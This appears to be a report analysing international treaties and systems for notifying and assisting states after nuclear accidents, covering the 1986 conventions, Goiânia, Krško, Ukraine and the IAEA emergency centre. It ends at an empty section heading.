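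Italy first proposed requiring states to report any accident with a significant release of radioactive material, whether or not the material crossed a border. When that failed, Italy joined Austria and Switzerland in proposing a compromise that would also have required a state to report an accident if it had taken emergency measures to protect its own population.

Switzerland's expert said that early notification would help even countries that were not yet in danger. Since the wind might change, they could use the time to prepare their monitoring and warning systems. Their governments could also correct misleading press reports. He thought that the country where the accident happened would benefit too, because it could prepare for the effects on its tourism and trade.

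Some experts answered that the proposal went beyond the Board's mandate. Italy's expert replied that the mandate was hardly precise. The Board had asked for early notification of accidents "with possible transboundary effects" and had not mentioned radiological significance. He seems right about the wording, but the proposal needed consensus and did not get it.

The Netherlands took a softer line. Its expert said that any accident serious enough to set off an extensive response outside the plant counted as one with possible effects abroad. He would have liked Article 1 to state this, but accepted the final text because he believed the other experts shared this understanding. In September the Dutch government asked IAEA members to voluntarily report all accidents that led to an emergency response beyond the site. The conference referred this and other proposals to the Board for later discussion.

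A trigger based on the protective measures a government takes at home has a clear advantage over the one in Article 1, because outsiders can see whether it has been met. In the hypothetical case, the government would have had to notify other states once it ordered people to leave the five-kilometre zone, whatever the estimated dose across the border. At Chernobyl, the Soviet Union would have had a duty to notify when buses evacuated Pripyat on Sunday afternoon, 31 hours before it announced the accident.

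The same trigger would not have required notification on the Saturday, because the authorities had not yet evacuated anyone. It could also give a government that wanted to avoid publicity a reason to delay protecting its own people. It would probably have been best to keep both triggers, so that either one was enough. The European Union later adopted a wider trigger for its own members.

The experts also dropped an article from an early draft that would have required countries that detected contamination to send their measurements to the IAEA, which would have distributed them to other affected states. According to Argentina's expert, the article was dropped because of a legal argument that information about the same accident from two sources might overlap. He considered the article vital for tracking the spread of a release. Without it, the treaty does not require a country that detects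 contamination, as Sweden did after Chernobyl in April 1986, to share its measurements.

### Membership and attempts to amend the treaty

The convention now has 136 parties. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the four that are not states are the European Atomic Energy Community, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Kyrgyzstan joined most recently, in 2025. Every country with a working nuclear power plant is a party. North Korea, which has reactors, signed in 1986 and announced that it would apply the treaty provisionally, but it has not ratified it.

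Changing the treaty is difficult. Under Article 14 any party can propose an amendment, but a majority of the parties (67 of 132) must request a conference to consider it, and two-thirds of all parties (88) must then vote to adopt it. The amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, so a government that disliked a stricter duty could keep the old one.

The best-known attempt followed the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Russia's president sent proposals to other leaders and the IAEA on 26 April 2011, the 25th anniversary of Chernobyl, and Russia presented them at a ministerial conference in Vienna that June. Lysenko, then head of international cooperation at Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, described them in *Is the Nuclear Renaissance Over?* (2011). A state would be required to notify the IAEA and all interested parties immediately, within "a very narrow time frame",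 and to give an early estimate of the accident's severity on the international event scale. The public would also receive more information.

Notification was already compulsory, so the proposal's main additions would have been a time limit and a severity estimate. A deadline would have removed some of the room for delay that the word "forthwith" allowed. As Lysenko described it, the proposal did not replace the undefined threshold, so a government could still have decided that its accident fell below it. An early severity rating would have helped other countries judge how serious an accident was, though the state reporting it would have chosen the rating.

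It is unclear whether Russia ever proposed an amendment under Article 14 of the Early Notification Convention. In its national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, Russia described the June package as amendments to that treaty (Russian Federation, 2012). The Early Notification Convention still has its 1986 wording, with no numerical threshold and no deadline in hours.

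## The Assistance Convention in use, from Goiânia to Ukraine

The experts who drafted the notification treaty in the summer of 1986 also drafted the Assistance Convention, which covers emergency help. It took effect on 26 February 1987, after Norway, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus had consented to it. Brazil invoked it seven months later. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives the full text.

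The Assistance Convention avoids the threshold that divided the experts over notification. A government can ask for help in any nuclear accident or radiological emergency, and the treaty defines neither term. The government does not have to show that radioactive material may cross a border or that the release is significant. But the treaty does not require governments to ask for help or to accept it.

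### How a state asks for help

Under Article 2, a party that needs assistance may ask any other party (directly or through the IAEA), the IAEA itself or, where appropriate, another intergovernmental organisation. The accident need not have happened in the country asking for help, so a country downwind of a damaged reactor could ask for monitoring equipment even if the reactor's own government wanted no help.

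The requesting state must specify the scope and type of help it needs. Where practicable, it must also give the helper enough information to judge what it can provide. If a government facing an unfamiliar accident doesn't know what to ask for, the two sides decide together. Under Article 5 the IAEA can also supply resources for an initial assessment.

A government that receives a request must "promptly" decide whether it can help, and reply with the scope and terms of what it can offer. It has no duty to send anything. The duty to answer still has some value, because a country that gets a quick refusal can ask someone else.

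When a state requests help, the IAEA must provide the resources it has set aside for emergencies and pass the request on to states and organisations that may have what is needed. It must also coordinate the international help if the requesting state wishes. It must do this for its own members as well as for parties to the convention, so an IAEA member can use the procedure before joining the convention.

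Each party must name a contact point, as under the notification treaty, but here the contact point needs authority to make requests and accept offers. Help can also include medical treatment or temporary shelter in another country. Other parties must try to ease the passage of teams and equipment through their territory.

### Control, confidentiality and cost

Under Article 3, the requesting state directs and supervises all the work on its territory unless the two sides agree otherwise. The assisting party should consult the requesting state and appoint someone to run its own team, and that person works with the local authorities. The requesting state provides local facilities and protects the team and its equipment, which remains the assisting party's property. If patients go abroad for treatment, the country that receives them coordinates their care. Either side can ask to end the assistance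 at any time, after consulting the other and giving written notice.

Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. The helper must also "make every effort" to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its work. These rules make it easier for a government to admit foreigners to a sensitive site. They could also make a foreign team hesitate to contradict a host that is playing down the accident.

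The helper may work without charge or ask to be reimbursed. When deciding, it must consider the nature and origin of the accident and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state must pay promptly, although the helper can waive or postpone payment. The treaty creates no common fund to cover these costs.

### Immunity, claims and the right to opt out

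Foreign experts who handle radioactive material in an emergency face legal as well as physical risks. Suppose a visiting technician driving a recovered source to a storage site crashes into a shop. Under Article 10, the host government may not sue the technician or the helping state. It must deal with the shopkeeper's claim and bear the cost, and it must compensate the helper if the technician is hurt or the instruments in the vehicle are destroyed. The only exception in the article itself is for wilful misconduct.

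A state can refuse some of these duties by making a declaration when it joins:

| Provision | Duty of the requesting state | What a state may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8, paragraphs 2 and 3 | Give helpers immunity from arrest and legal proceedings, exempt them from taxes, and protect their equipment from seizure | All or part |
| Article 10, paragraph 2 | Bring no claims against helpers, take over other people's claims, and compensate helpers for injuries and lost equipment | All or part, or only in cases of gross negligence |

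As in the notification treaty, a state can opt out of arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It cannot opt out of the duty to answer a request, the host state's control of the work or the confidentiality rules.

Many governments have used these options, according to the declarations to the IAEA convention in the Dutch treaty database. Argentina, Canada, France, India and Iran have declined both provisions in full, and Australia has declined the immunities. Austria, China and Finland accept the rules on claims except where the helper was grossly negligent. Eritrea allows lawsuits over accidents caused by a visiting official's vehicle, so the shopkeeper could sue there.

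These declarations limit what a state owes to the people who come to help it. A team entering France after an accident could not rely on the detailed immunities in Article 8. It would have only that article's vaguer guarantee of "necessary" privileges and immunities, or have to wait for the two governments to agree on terms. Negotiating during an emergency would take up time the treaty was supposed to save.

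### Goiânia, 1987

Goiânia is the capital of Goiás, a state in central Brazil. Around the end of 1985 a private radiotherapy clinic there moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. Its licence required it to inform the licensing authority, but it did not. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the partial demolition of the old building then left the machine completely unprotected.

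On 13 September 1987 two people removed the part of the machine that held the source, thinking it might have scrap value. They took it home, tried to dismantle it and sold the remains to a junkyard owner. The caesium was in a salt that dissolves and spreads easily, and it glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look at it, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. Some people daubed the powder on their skin.

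Several of them fell ill, but nobody at first connected the symptoms with radiation. Eventually one of the people affected suspected the capsule and took what was left of it to the city's public health department. According to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, a doctor recognised the signs of radiation exposure on 28 September, and the next day a physicist measured high radiation levels and alerted the authorities, 16 days after the source was removed from its machine.

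Health workers screened about 112,000 people, many of them in the city's Olympic stadium, and found 249 who were contaminated. Nearly three-quarters of those screened had come on their own initiative because they were afraid. Twenty people needed hospital treatment. Four of them, including a six-year-old girl, died within four weeks of admission. The authorities found significant contamination in 85 houses, evacuated 200 people from 41 of them and eventually demolished seven. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

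Brazil informed the IAEA soon after the discovery and asked for assistance under the new convention. The agency arranged for American medical experts to come, and sent its own experts and dosimeters, which measure the radiation a person has received. France, West Germany, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supplied monitoring equipment through the agency. Argentina, France, West Germany, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States also sent experts and equipment directly to Brazil. Four countries therefore helped both directly and through the agency, as Article 2 allows.

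Brazil was not a party to the convention at the time. It had signed in September 1986 but did not ratify until December 1990, and the treaty bound it only from January 1991. According to the IAEA, nine states promised on signing to apply the treaty provisionally, but Brazil was not one of them. Of the nine countries that sent help, only Hungary and the Soviet Union were already parties. West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had promised to apply the treaty provisionally, while Argentina, France, Israel and the United States joined between 1988 and 1990.

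The IAEA called Goiânia the first test of its role under the convention. The procedure worked well, as Brazil knew whom to ask and help came from several countries at once. But the case is much weaker evidence of the effect of a binding treaty, because neither Brazil nor most of the countries that helped had yet accepted the convention.

Foreign help was also a small part of the response. More than 700 people took part, including staff of Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission, soldiers and employees of private companies. The IAEA judged that the commission's institutes were capable of managing the accident, partly because an earlier cooperation programme with the agency had built laboratories and trained staff, including a physician who proved particularly useful. The report containing this judgement relied mainly on information from experts the Brazilian government had chosen, although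 an international panel reviewed the accident. If the judgement is right, the earlier cooperation may have mattered as much as the help that came after the accident.

Brazil then let other countries examine what had gone wrong. *Goiania's Legacy*, from the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), a professional body, credits Brazil's request for a review with making accident reporting more open. The IAEA said it intended to publish a detailed account of every serious radiological accident from then on.

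### RANET and the assistance action plan

Article 2 also requires parties to tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could lend, and on what financial terms. The agency's register of these is the Response and Assistance Network, or RANET. A state might register a team that searches for lost radioactive sources, a laboratory that estimates radiation doses from blood samples, or a hospital that can treat radiation burns. A registered state can still decline a request, as the convention allows.

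When a country asks for help, the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC), which coordinates assistance, can search the register for suitable capabilities and approach the states that hold them. Those states then decide what to offer. Before anyone travels, the requesting state, the helpers and the agency agree on an assistance action plan.

This last step can fill gaps in the treaty. Article 3 lets the two sides change the usual arrangements for control, Article 7 lets the helper choose whether to charge, and the opt-outs leave a visiting team's legal protection in doubt. A written plan lets the participants settle these questions before the team starts work near a radioactive source. But the plan takes time to draw up, and help can be delayed if the participants are slow to agree.

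### Why lost sources lead to more requests than reactors

Most later requests for assistance, like the one after Goiânia, have concerned lost or misused radiation sources rather than reactors. The simplest explanation is that accidents with sources are more common. The IAEA counted 80 serious radiation accidents reported worldwide between 1945 and 1987, 27 at nuclear facilities and 53 in industry, research and medicine. Accidents had become less frequent at nuclear facilities and more frequent elsewhere.

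Apart from Chernobyl, the deaths follow a similar pattern. Chernobyl workers accounted for 29 of the 59 deaths in these accidents. All 19 members of the public who died were in accidents outside the nuclear industry, and 17 of them died because of lost, stolen or abandoned sources in Mexico, Algeria, Morocco and Brazil. The count covers only reported accidents and leaves out exposures beyond the Chernobyl site, so it understates the total harm.

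Location also matters, because a scrapyard lacks the staff who understand radiation and the measuring instruments that a reactor has. Nearly every IAEA member uses radiation sources in its hospitals, factories or laboratories, while only a minority run power reactors. Many countries also have few doctors who have ever seen a radiation injury. According to the IAEA, doctors have mistaken such injuries for insect bites, snake bites, viral infections and chemical poisoning.

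Foreign help is also well suited to this kind of accident. A small team of specialists can find a missing source, estimate the doses of the people who touched it and advise on treatment, and a foreign hospital can take a few patients. A large reactor accident, however, may need thousands of workers who know the plant, and the most likely place to find them is the country that built and runs it.

### Why a government might not ask

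A government can't request assistance for an accident it doesn't know about. In Goiânia, contamination spread through the city before the authorities knew there had been an accident. Less visible accidents may never come to light. The IAEA suspected that some serious ones had gone unreported, such as injuries to the hands of industrial radiographers, who use radioactive sources to check welds and castings.

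Publicity is a stronger deterrent for a government that does know. After the accident, sales of Goiás's main products, including cattle, cereals and cotton goods, fell by a quarter, and some residents of Goiânia faced discrimination, even from relatives. Brazil could hardly have hidden the accident that caused these losses while crowds were queuing at a stadium. But a government with one injured worker and no contaminated streets might reasonably expect a request to the IAEA to attract attention that the accident would not.

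The terms of the convention may also discourage governments from asking for help. A country has to ask before it knows which states will help and how much they will charge. Unless it has opted out, it accepts liability for most of the damage its helpers cause. RANET can reduce the uncertainty over cost if states register their terms in advance. Paperwork is another possible obstacle, and the IAEA's report on the Goiânia accident urged the agency to keep its emergency help "unbureaucratic".

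A country may also bypass the agency. It can ask a friendly government directly, as Article 2 permits, and get the same experts with less publicity. A low number of requests to the IAEA is therefore poor evidence that few countries needed or received help.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine's request is unusual in its size and purpose. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the IAEA has coordinated deliveries meant mainly to keep Ukraine's nuclear sites safe during the war. Ukraine operates several nuclear power plants, which all depend on outside electricity, spare parts and staff who can get to work.

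Ukraine has belonged to the Assistance Convention since it took effect in 1987, so it can request help under Article 2. That article covers help "in the event of" an accident or emergency, but much of what Ukraine has received is for preventing one. A government could argue that fighting near a reactor is already a radiological emergency, since the treaty does not define the term. Article 5 is a clearer basis for preventive help because it does not require that an accident has happened. It allows the IAEA to help a party or member, on request, with emergency plans, training, radiation monitoring and "other appropriate matters". Which article applies has little practical effect while donors are willing to pay, because the convention would not oblige them to help even after an accident.

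The value of the deliveries has grown. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's Board that five shipments since November 2023 had brought the total to more than €8.5 million, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA provided Ukraine with EUR 8.5M worth of equipment since war started*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Since war start, IAEA supplies Ukraine with nuclear safety equipment* reported that the total had passed €19 million by 24 July 2025. In April 2026, on the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, the Lokmat Times quoted totals from Grossi of €25 million for equipment and €3 million for medical supplies.

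The equipment is mostly practical and often modest. Modern Power Systems' *IAEA steps up assistance to Ukraine's nuclear industry* lists a whole-body counter, which measures radioactivity inside a person, for the South Ukraine plant and a forklift for a company that handles radioactive material. Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for that round of deliveries. Denmark, Germany, Italy and Japan paid for another shipment, described in an IAEA update on ReliefWeb, which took ventilators and sterilisers to a hospital and heart monitors to a radiation medicine centre in Kyiv.

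Some of the help addresses the risk of a meltdown more directly. In 2024 the IAEA, France and Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear power company, agreed on the supply of spare parts for the emergency diesel generators at the South Ukraine plant, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine to receive vital spare parts for nuclear plants*. These generators power the fuel's cooling if the plant loses its grid connection. A Russian air attack on 26 August that year had seriously disrupted Ukraine's electricity supply.

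The programme also covers the people who run the plants. Ukrinform's *IAEA provides Ukraine with 5M euros worth of equipment* reported that Grossi was planning medical equipment and psychological support for all operating staff. Andriy Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, later thanked him for a summer recovery programme for nuclear workers' children, organised with help from Austria and Poland. Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha after meeting with Grossi* reported that, according to Sybiha, the IAEA would also send missions to 19 electrical substations that the nuclear plants need to operate safely. He called it the agency's largest deployment of its kind.

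The war has also exposed a problem with Article 3, which puts the requesting state in charge of assistance "within its territory" and so assumes that the state controls that territory. Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, since March 2022. Ukraine can request help for the plant, but it cannot admit a foreign team, protect its members or supervise their work there without Russian cooperation. Russia is also a party to the convention, but the treaty has no rule for a nuclear site that one party owns and another controls.

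## ECURIE and bilateral agreements: the Krško alert of 2008

The experts who drafted the Early Notification Convention rejected a rule that would have required a state to report any accident for which it took emergency measures at home. The European Community adopted a similar rule for its own members in the *Council Decision of 14 December 1987* (Council of the European Communities, 1987), which is the legal basis of the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE).

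A 1980 directive already required members to notify their neighbours and the European Commission, the Community's executive body, of any accident that exposed the population to radiation, but only "when the circumstances so require". According to the preamble to the 1987 decision, Chernobyl had shown that the Commission needed prompt information in an agreed format.

### What triggers an ECURIE message

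Under Article 1 of the decision, a member must report when it decides to take "measures of a wide-spread nature" to protect the public in a radiological emergency. The emergency may follow an accident at home or abroad, or the detection of abnormal radioactivity that is likely to harm the health of the member's population. A high reading doesn't create the duty unless the government decides to act on it. The decision does not specify how many people a measure must cover to count as widespread.

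The state must then "forthwith" tell the Commission, and any member the emergency may affect, what measures it is taking and why. Where possible, it should announce the measures before they begin. The Commission immediately forwards the information to all the other members, including those the reporting state thought were in no danger. Every member must keep a contact point available around the clock, and the Commission and the members must test their procedures regularly.

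The required information is close to the convention's list, but also includes measurements of food, animal feed and drinking water, and the steps taken to inform the public. Members may, however, withhold information to protect national security, an exception that the convention lacks.

Countries that receive a message also have duties that the convention does not impose. They must tell the Commission what measures they take in response, and report the radioactivity they measure in food, water and the environment.

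Suppose a factory in central Spain that makes radioactive material for hospitals catches fire. Iodine-131 may escape, and the government tells 20,000 people to stay indoors. Forecasters calculate that the plume will be too dilute to matter by the time it reaches Portugal or France. Spain must report the fire through ECURIE because it has taken a widespread protective measure. Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention does not require a report, because the release would have no radiological safety significance for another state.

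The ECURIE rule is narrower than the convention when a release threatens only another country. If a reactor stands on a border and the wind blows straight into the neighbouring country, the government of the country with the reactor may have no reason to take protective measures at home. The convention would still require it to notify the neighbour of a significant release. The ECURIE decision would require a report only from the neighbour, once the neighbour decided to protect its own people. The decision leaves members' other treaty duties intact, so a state bound by both instruments must report if either trigger applies.

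### EURDEP and routine radiation readings

European governments also share radiation readings outside emergencies, through the European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP), which the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs. Automatic stations across most of Europe measure the gamma dose rate, the intensity of penetrating radiation at one spot, and national networks send the results to a common database. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community already required members to monitor radioactivity continuously and report the levels to the Commission.

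These readings do not depend on a government's judgement that an accident is serious. If a radioactive cloud crosses several countries, officials elsewhere can watch the dose rate rise at one station after another. But rain can also raise the dose rate by washing natural radioactivity out of the air, so a rise needs interpretation. The stations also cannot detect trouble inside a reactor before radioactive material escapes.

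### The leak at Krško

Krško is Slovenia's only nuclear power plant. Croatia owns half of it, and Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, puts it 30 kilometres from Zagreb, the Croatian capital. On 4 June 2008 the operators noticed water leaking from the primary system, which carries heat away from the reactor fuel.

The leak was small, at about 3 cubic metres an hour, and stayed inside the containment building. But it exceeded the limit in the plant's operating rules, so the operators had to shut the reactor down. They did so gradually, by the normal procedure and without needing any safety systems, according to *Information on unusual event* (2008) by NEK, the plant's operating company. A failed valve on a two-inch temperature measurement line caused the leak. No radioactive material escaped from the plant. *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia’s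 Krsko* (Dalton, 2008) reported a provisional rating of level 0, the lowest on the international scale.

The Republic of Slovenia's *Annual Report 2008 on the Radiation and Nuclear Safety* gives the times of the messages:

| Local time, 4 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:07 | Operators detect the leak |
| 15:56 | The plant declares an "unusual event" and notifies the Slovenian authorities |
| 16:09 | The head of the nuclear regulator learns of the leak |
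| 17:38 | The regulator sends its first ECURIE message to the Commission |
| 18:00 | The Commission's ECURIE office forwards it to national centres across Europe |
| 18:16 | The regulator issues a press release |
| 18:35 to 19:00 | The regulator reports to the IAEA, Austria, Hungary, Croatia and Italy |
| About 19:30 | The Commission issues a press release |
| 19:50 | The reactor's chain reaction stops |

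The Commission said that a "loss of coolant" had occurred and that the plant was shutting down safely. It added that "no discharge to the environment has been identified", according to an AFP report carried by Trend. The statement was accurate, but "loss of coolant" also refers to a class of accident that can melt the fuel. Reporters across Europe began calling the authorities and continued into the next day.

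An EU spokesman said this was the first use of the alert system, according to Digges. But DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008) quotes the same spokesman as saying that countries used ECURIE often and that few messages were serious enough to forward to every member. Both statements can be true if he was distinguishing alerts from routine messages. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *ECURIE* says that since 2001 members have also been able to send voluntary "information" messages about smaller events.

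### The exercise form

While the Commission was alerting the whole EU, some of Slovenia's neighbours had received a message that described the leak as a drill. Austria, Italy and Hungary complained. Janez Podobnik, the Slovenian environment minister, admitted that the regulator had used a form with the word "exercise" on it and called this a human error.

Press accounts disagree about how the mistake happened. Digges reports that the regulator sent the faulty notice before it alerted the Commission, and that for some hours Austria, Croatia and Hungary did not know what was happening. Nuclear Engineering International's *Krsko coolant concern* attributes the mistake to the Commission's warning. That is unlikely, because Podobnik admitted that the Slovenian regulator had chosen the form and said it had already apologised.

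How long the confusion lasted is less clear. The regulator's report does not mention the exercise form, and the times it gives for the messages to neighbours may be for corrected versions. By its account, however, the genuine ECURIE alert had gone out by 18:00, so the Austrian, Hungarian and Italian centres should have had it by then. Their governments would then have had to choose between two contradictory messages, rather than relying on the false one for hours. The IAEA also said that it had notified all four neighbours immediately.

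Croatia had a different complaint. Pavle Kalinić, the head of its emergencies bureau, told Digges he had heard about the leak from "friends from Austria". Croatia was outside the EU until 2013, so the ECURIE decision did not entitle it to a copy of the alert. The regulator reported that it notified Croatia that evening, so the message may have gone to a different office. One Croatian radio station accused HEP, the national electricity company, of keeping the leak secret for more than three hours.

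These delays could have mattered in a serious accident. The regulator began sending its reports to the neighbours almost three and a half hours after the operators noticed the leak. A wind of 5 metres per second would carry a plume 30 kilometres in 100 minutes. But the regulator knew that nothing had escaped and had less reason to hurry, so the Krško times do not show how fast it would have acted in an emergency.

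### What the false alarm cost

Neither set of rules required Slovenia to report the leak. Slovenia had taken no measures to protect the public, no radioactive material had escaped the plant, and the small leak was unlikely to cause a release significant for other countries. ECURIE members met the Commission in Brussels that November and concluded that the alert had been unnecessary.

The alarm did little direct harm. Austria measured radiation at the border and found no increase, and Podobnik said that nobody had needed protective measures. Much of the burden fell on Slovenia, which faced a day of press enquiries and public criticism from other ministers. Josef Pröll, Austria's environment minister, questioned whether his country could trust the Slovenian alarm system. If governments expect this treatment after reporting a minor event, they may wait longer to report the next one.

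Sigmar Gabriel, the German environment minister, took the opposite view. "I prefer to have an unnecessary alert, than to have too few alerts," he said. This preference is reasonable when an unnecessary alert causes a day of confusion and a missed accident could leave people unprotected. It is less convincing if alerts are so frequent that officials may start to ignore them, but ECURIE had issued only one in about twenty years.

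The exercise form was potentially the more dangerous mistake because it could make officials ignore a real release, while a false alarm makes them check something harmless. In this case the neighbours had several sources of information, and the contradiction between them exposed the error. A country that received only the exercise form would have had no reason to question it.

The November meeting did not discourage countries from reporting similar events, but in future they would announce them as information messages with the keyword "incident". The Commission clarified when to send an alert and agreed to consult the country concerned before issuing a press release, though it kept the right to inform the public. The members agreed that the Commission's June press release had been too alarming. A Slovenian government inquiry found that the authorities had acted broadly as expected, but recommended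 better procedures for emergency information.

### What bilateral agreements add

Neighbouring states can also agree on their own rules, as Article 9 of the Early Notification Convention provides. Britain had such an agreement with France from 1983, before the convention existed, and concluded others with Norway and Denmark in 1987, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament.

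Bilateral agreements can lower the threshold for a warning. Ukraine and Romania must warn each other of an accident that has released or could release radioactive material onto the other's territory, according to a summary of the *Agreement between the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine and the Government* in FAOLEX, the legal database of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. The summary includes no requirement that the release be significant. If the full text has none either, Ukraine must tell Romania about even a small release that Ukrainian officials could reasonably leave unreported under the convention. The warning must include the time, place and origin of the accident, the type of plant, the cause and the expected consequences.

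A May 2020 agreement between Lithuania and Belarus added a trigger based on measurements. Each country must inform the other immediately of a nuclear emergency, and also when its monitoring system shows a dose rate that could endanger public health, according to Belsat's *Belarus, Lithuania sign agreement on early reporting nuke incidents*. A country that detects such a dose rate must therefore report it even if it does not know the source. Belsat gives no figure for a dangerous dose rate, so some room for judgement remains.

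The signatories, Lithuania's nuclear regulator and Belarus's Ministry of Emergency Situations, were the offices that would handle the information. They also agreed to exchange information on nuclear safety. Belarus was then building two reactors near the Lithuanian border (Dalton, 2020, *Regulator Signs Nuclear Safety Agreement With Belarus*). Lithuania signed despite its concerns about the project's safety, since those concerns gave it more need of a warning from Belarus.

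Some neighbouring countries go further and agree to tell each other about minor events or to visit each other's plants. When such reports are routine, a regulator can report a leak like the one at Krško without suggesting an emergency. Visits help officials understand the plant they may receive a warning about and get to know the people who would send it.

### Ukraine ends its agreement with Belarus

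Bilateral agreements can also end when relations break down. On 17 September 2026 the Ukrainian government decided to terminate its 2001 agreement with Belarus on nuclear accident notification and radiation safety. It instructed its foreign ministry to notify Minsk, according to *Украина разорвала еще одно соглашение с Беларусью* (2026), a report by the independent Belarusian news site Charter97.

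The resolution gave no reasons, according to Сухоруков's *Украина прекращает действие соглашения об оповещении о ядерной аварии с Беларусью*. Earlier Ukrainian decisions suggest that the war was the motive. In June 2022 Ukraine's nuclear regulator ended its safety cooperation agreements with Russia, citing Russian aggression, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine terminates Russia nuclear agreements* (2022). In 2024 the government asked parliament to end a broader emergency agreement with Belarus. The bill's stated purpose was to end an agreement with a country that directly assists Russia's aggression, according to a committee document, Верховна Рада's *Про проект Закону (реєстр. № 0256 від 18.03.2024)* (2024).

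Ruslan Varankov, the Belarusian foreign ministry's spokesman, responded on 21 September 2026 that Minsk had not received formal notice and that the agreement would remain valid for six months after it received such notice, according to *Belarus’ FM on termination of nuclear accident notification agreement*, from the state outlet SB News. The summary in FAOLEX's *Agreement between the Government of Belarus and the Cabinet of Ministers* confirms the six-month term. If Varankov was right about the notice, the agreement cannot expire before late March 2027.

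Varankov said the main losses would be early warning, a 24-hour direct line and a yearly exchange of data on the safety of nuclear facilities. He accused Kyiv of undermining the protection of its own citizens. But Belarus may have more to lose, because its only nuclear power plant is near Lithuania, at the other end of the country from Ukraine, while the Chernobyl site is close to the Belarusian border.

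The basic duty to warn will survive the termination, because both countries remain parties to the Early Notification Convention. The 2001 agreement covers accidents with harmful effects across the border, and most of the information it requires is also on the convention's list. Under the convention, each country must still notify the other and the IAEA of a significant transboundary release, provide the available data, and answer questions from the other country if that country is affected. Each must also keep a contact point available at all times, so both should still have someone to call after the direct line is lost. A state can leave the convention one year after giving notice.

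## The IAEA Incident and Emergency Centre: contact points, reporting systems and exercises

Once the agreement between Ukraine and Belarus expires, warnings between them will depend on the Early Notification Convention and the Vienna office that runs its communications, the Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC). The IAEA set up the IEC in 2005. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh*, the centre works 24 hours a day, receiving and verifying information, issuing alerts and helping countries obtain assistance.

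The convention requires the agency to pass on notifications "forthwith" but does not specify how. The agency's operations manual for emergency communication sets out the procedure. The manual is guidance, so a government does not breach the convention merely by departing from it.

### From the contact point to other governments

In the earlier example of a reactor 40 kilometres from a border, the host country's government decides at 05:30 to warn other countries that it will vent the containment building at about 09:00.

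In practice, the contact point is often two offices. One is a warning desk staffed day and night, perhaps at a police or civil protection headquarters. The other, usually the nuclear regulator, understands the accident and is authorised to speak for the state. If the desk has to wake the regulator's staff before anyone can send a message, the neighbouring country has less time to prepare.

The regulator's duty officer then logs in to the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website for officials their governments have nominated. The officer fills in a standard form, which covers much the same data as Article 5 of the convention, and can leave fields blank to fill in later. Telephone and fax are the backups if the website or the country's internet connection fails.

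Before relaying a message, the IEC authenticates it by confirming that it came from an authorised office, for example by calling back on a registered number. It also verifies with the sender that the message is complete and that the centre has understood it. At Krško in 2008, such a call would probably have exposed the mistaken use of a form marked "exercise". But the Slovenian regulator sent the form directly to its neighbours, and a government that receives a message directly must check it itself.

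Neither check compares the message with the reactor's actual condition. If the government in the example reports that it expects a small release, the IEC can confirm that this is the government's estimate, but not that the estimate is right.

The IEC then publishes the message on USIE and alerts the contact points. The neighbour will probably want to know what the release contains and how long the venting will last. It can ask the accident state directly or through the IEC, which can post the answer for everyone. Posting the answer spares the regulator from answering the same question from dozens of governments while it manages the accident. Since 2011 the IEC has also had the job of assessing how an accident may develop.

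The accident state remains responsible for informing its own public, and the IAEA also issues statements. Differences in wording can cause alarm, as the European Commission found when it announced a "loss of coolant" at Krško. False reports are another problem. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the agency held a technical meeting in June 2025 on misinformation and public trust in emergencies, which covered false material produced by people and by AI.

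### Reports that the convention does not require

The IAEA's safety standards use a broader idea than the convention's "radiological safety significance". They define a "transnational emergency" as one of actual, potential or perceived radiological significance for more than one state. This covers a stolen dangerous source that may have crossed a border, and an accident that seriously disrupts trade or travel. The word "perceived" matters most because it gives officials a reason to report even when they are sure the dose abroad will be trivial, if people in the next country are likely to be frightened. Italy's expert wanted something close to this in 1986. However, the standards do not bind a state's own nuclear programme as the convention does.

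Governments also share reports of less urgent events that they have rated on the international event scale. The public can read some of them on the IAEA's *Events* page, which listed 24 in 2026. Most of the recent ones were minor, and none of those with a rating was above level 2. In Britain, for example, a courier delivered a package containing a selenium-75 source to the wrong address in Aberdeen. Spain's Cofrentes nuclear plant had steam isolation valves out of action for longer than its operating rules allow.

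These reports can take weeks or months to appear. Spain's came five weeks after the event, and an American report on a trainee radiographer's excessive dose took eight weeks. Britain took more than nine months to report that a worker had inhaled radioactive material, which routine health monitoring had detected. These delays are poor evidence of how fast the countries would send an emergency warning, because a rating normally follows an investigation. For the same reason, the number of published events doesn't measure how many emergencies occurred.

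### The joint plan and the monitoring map

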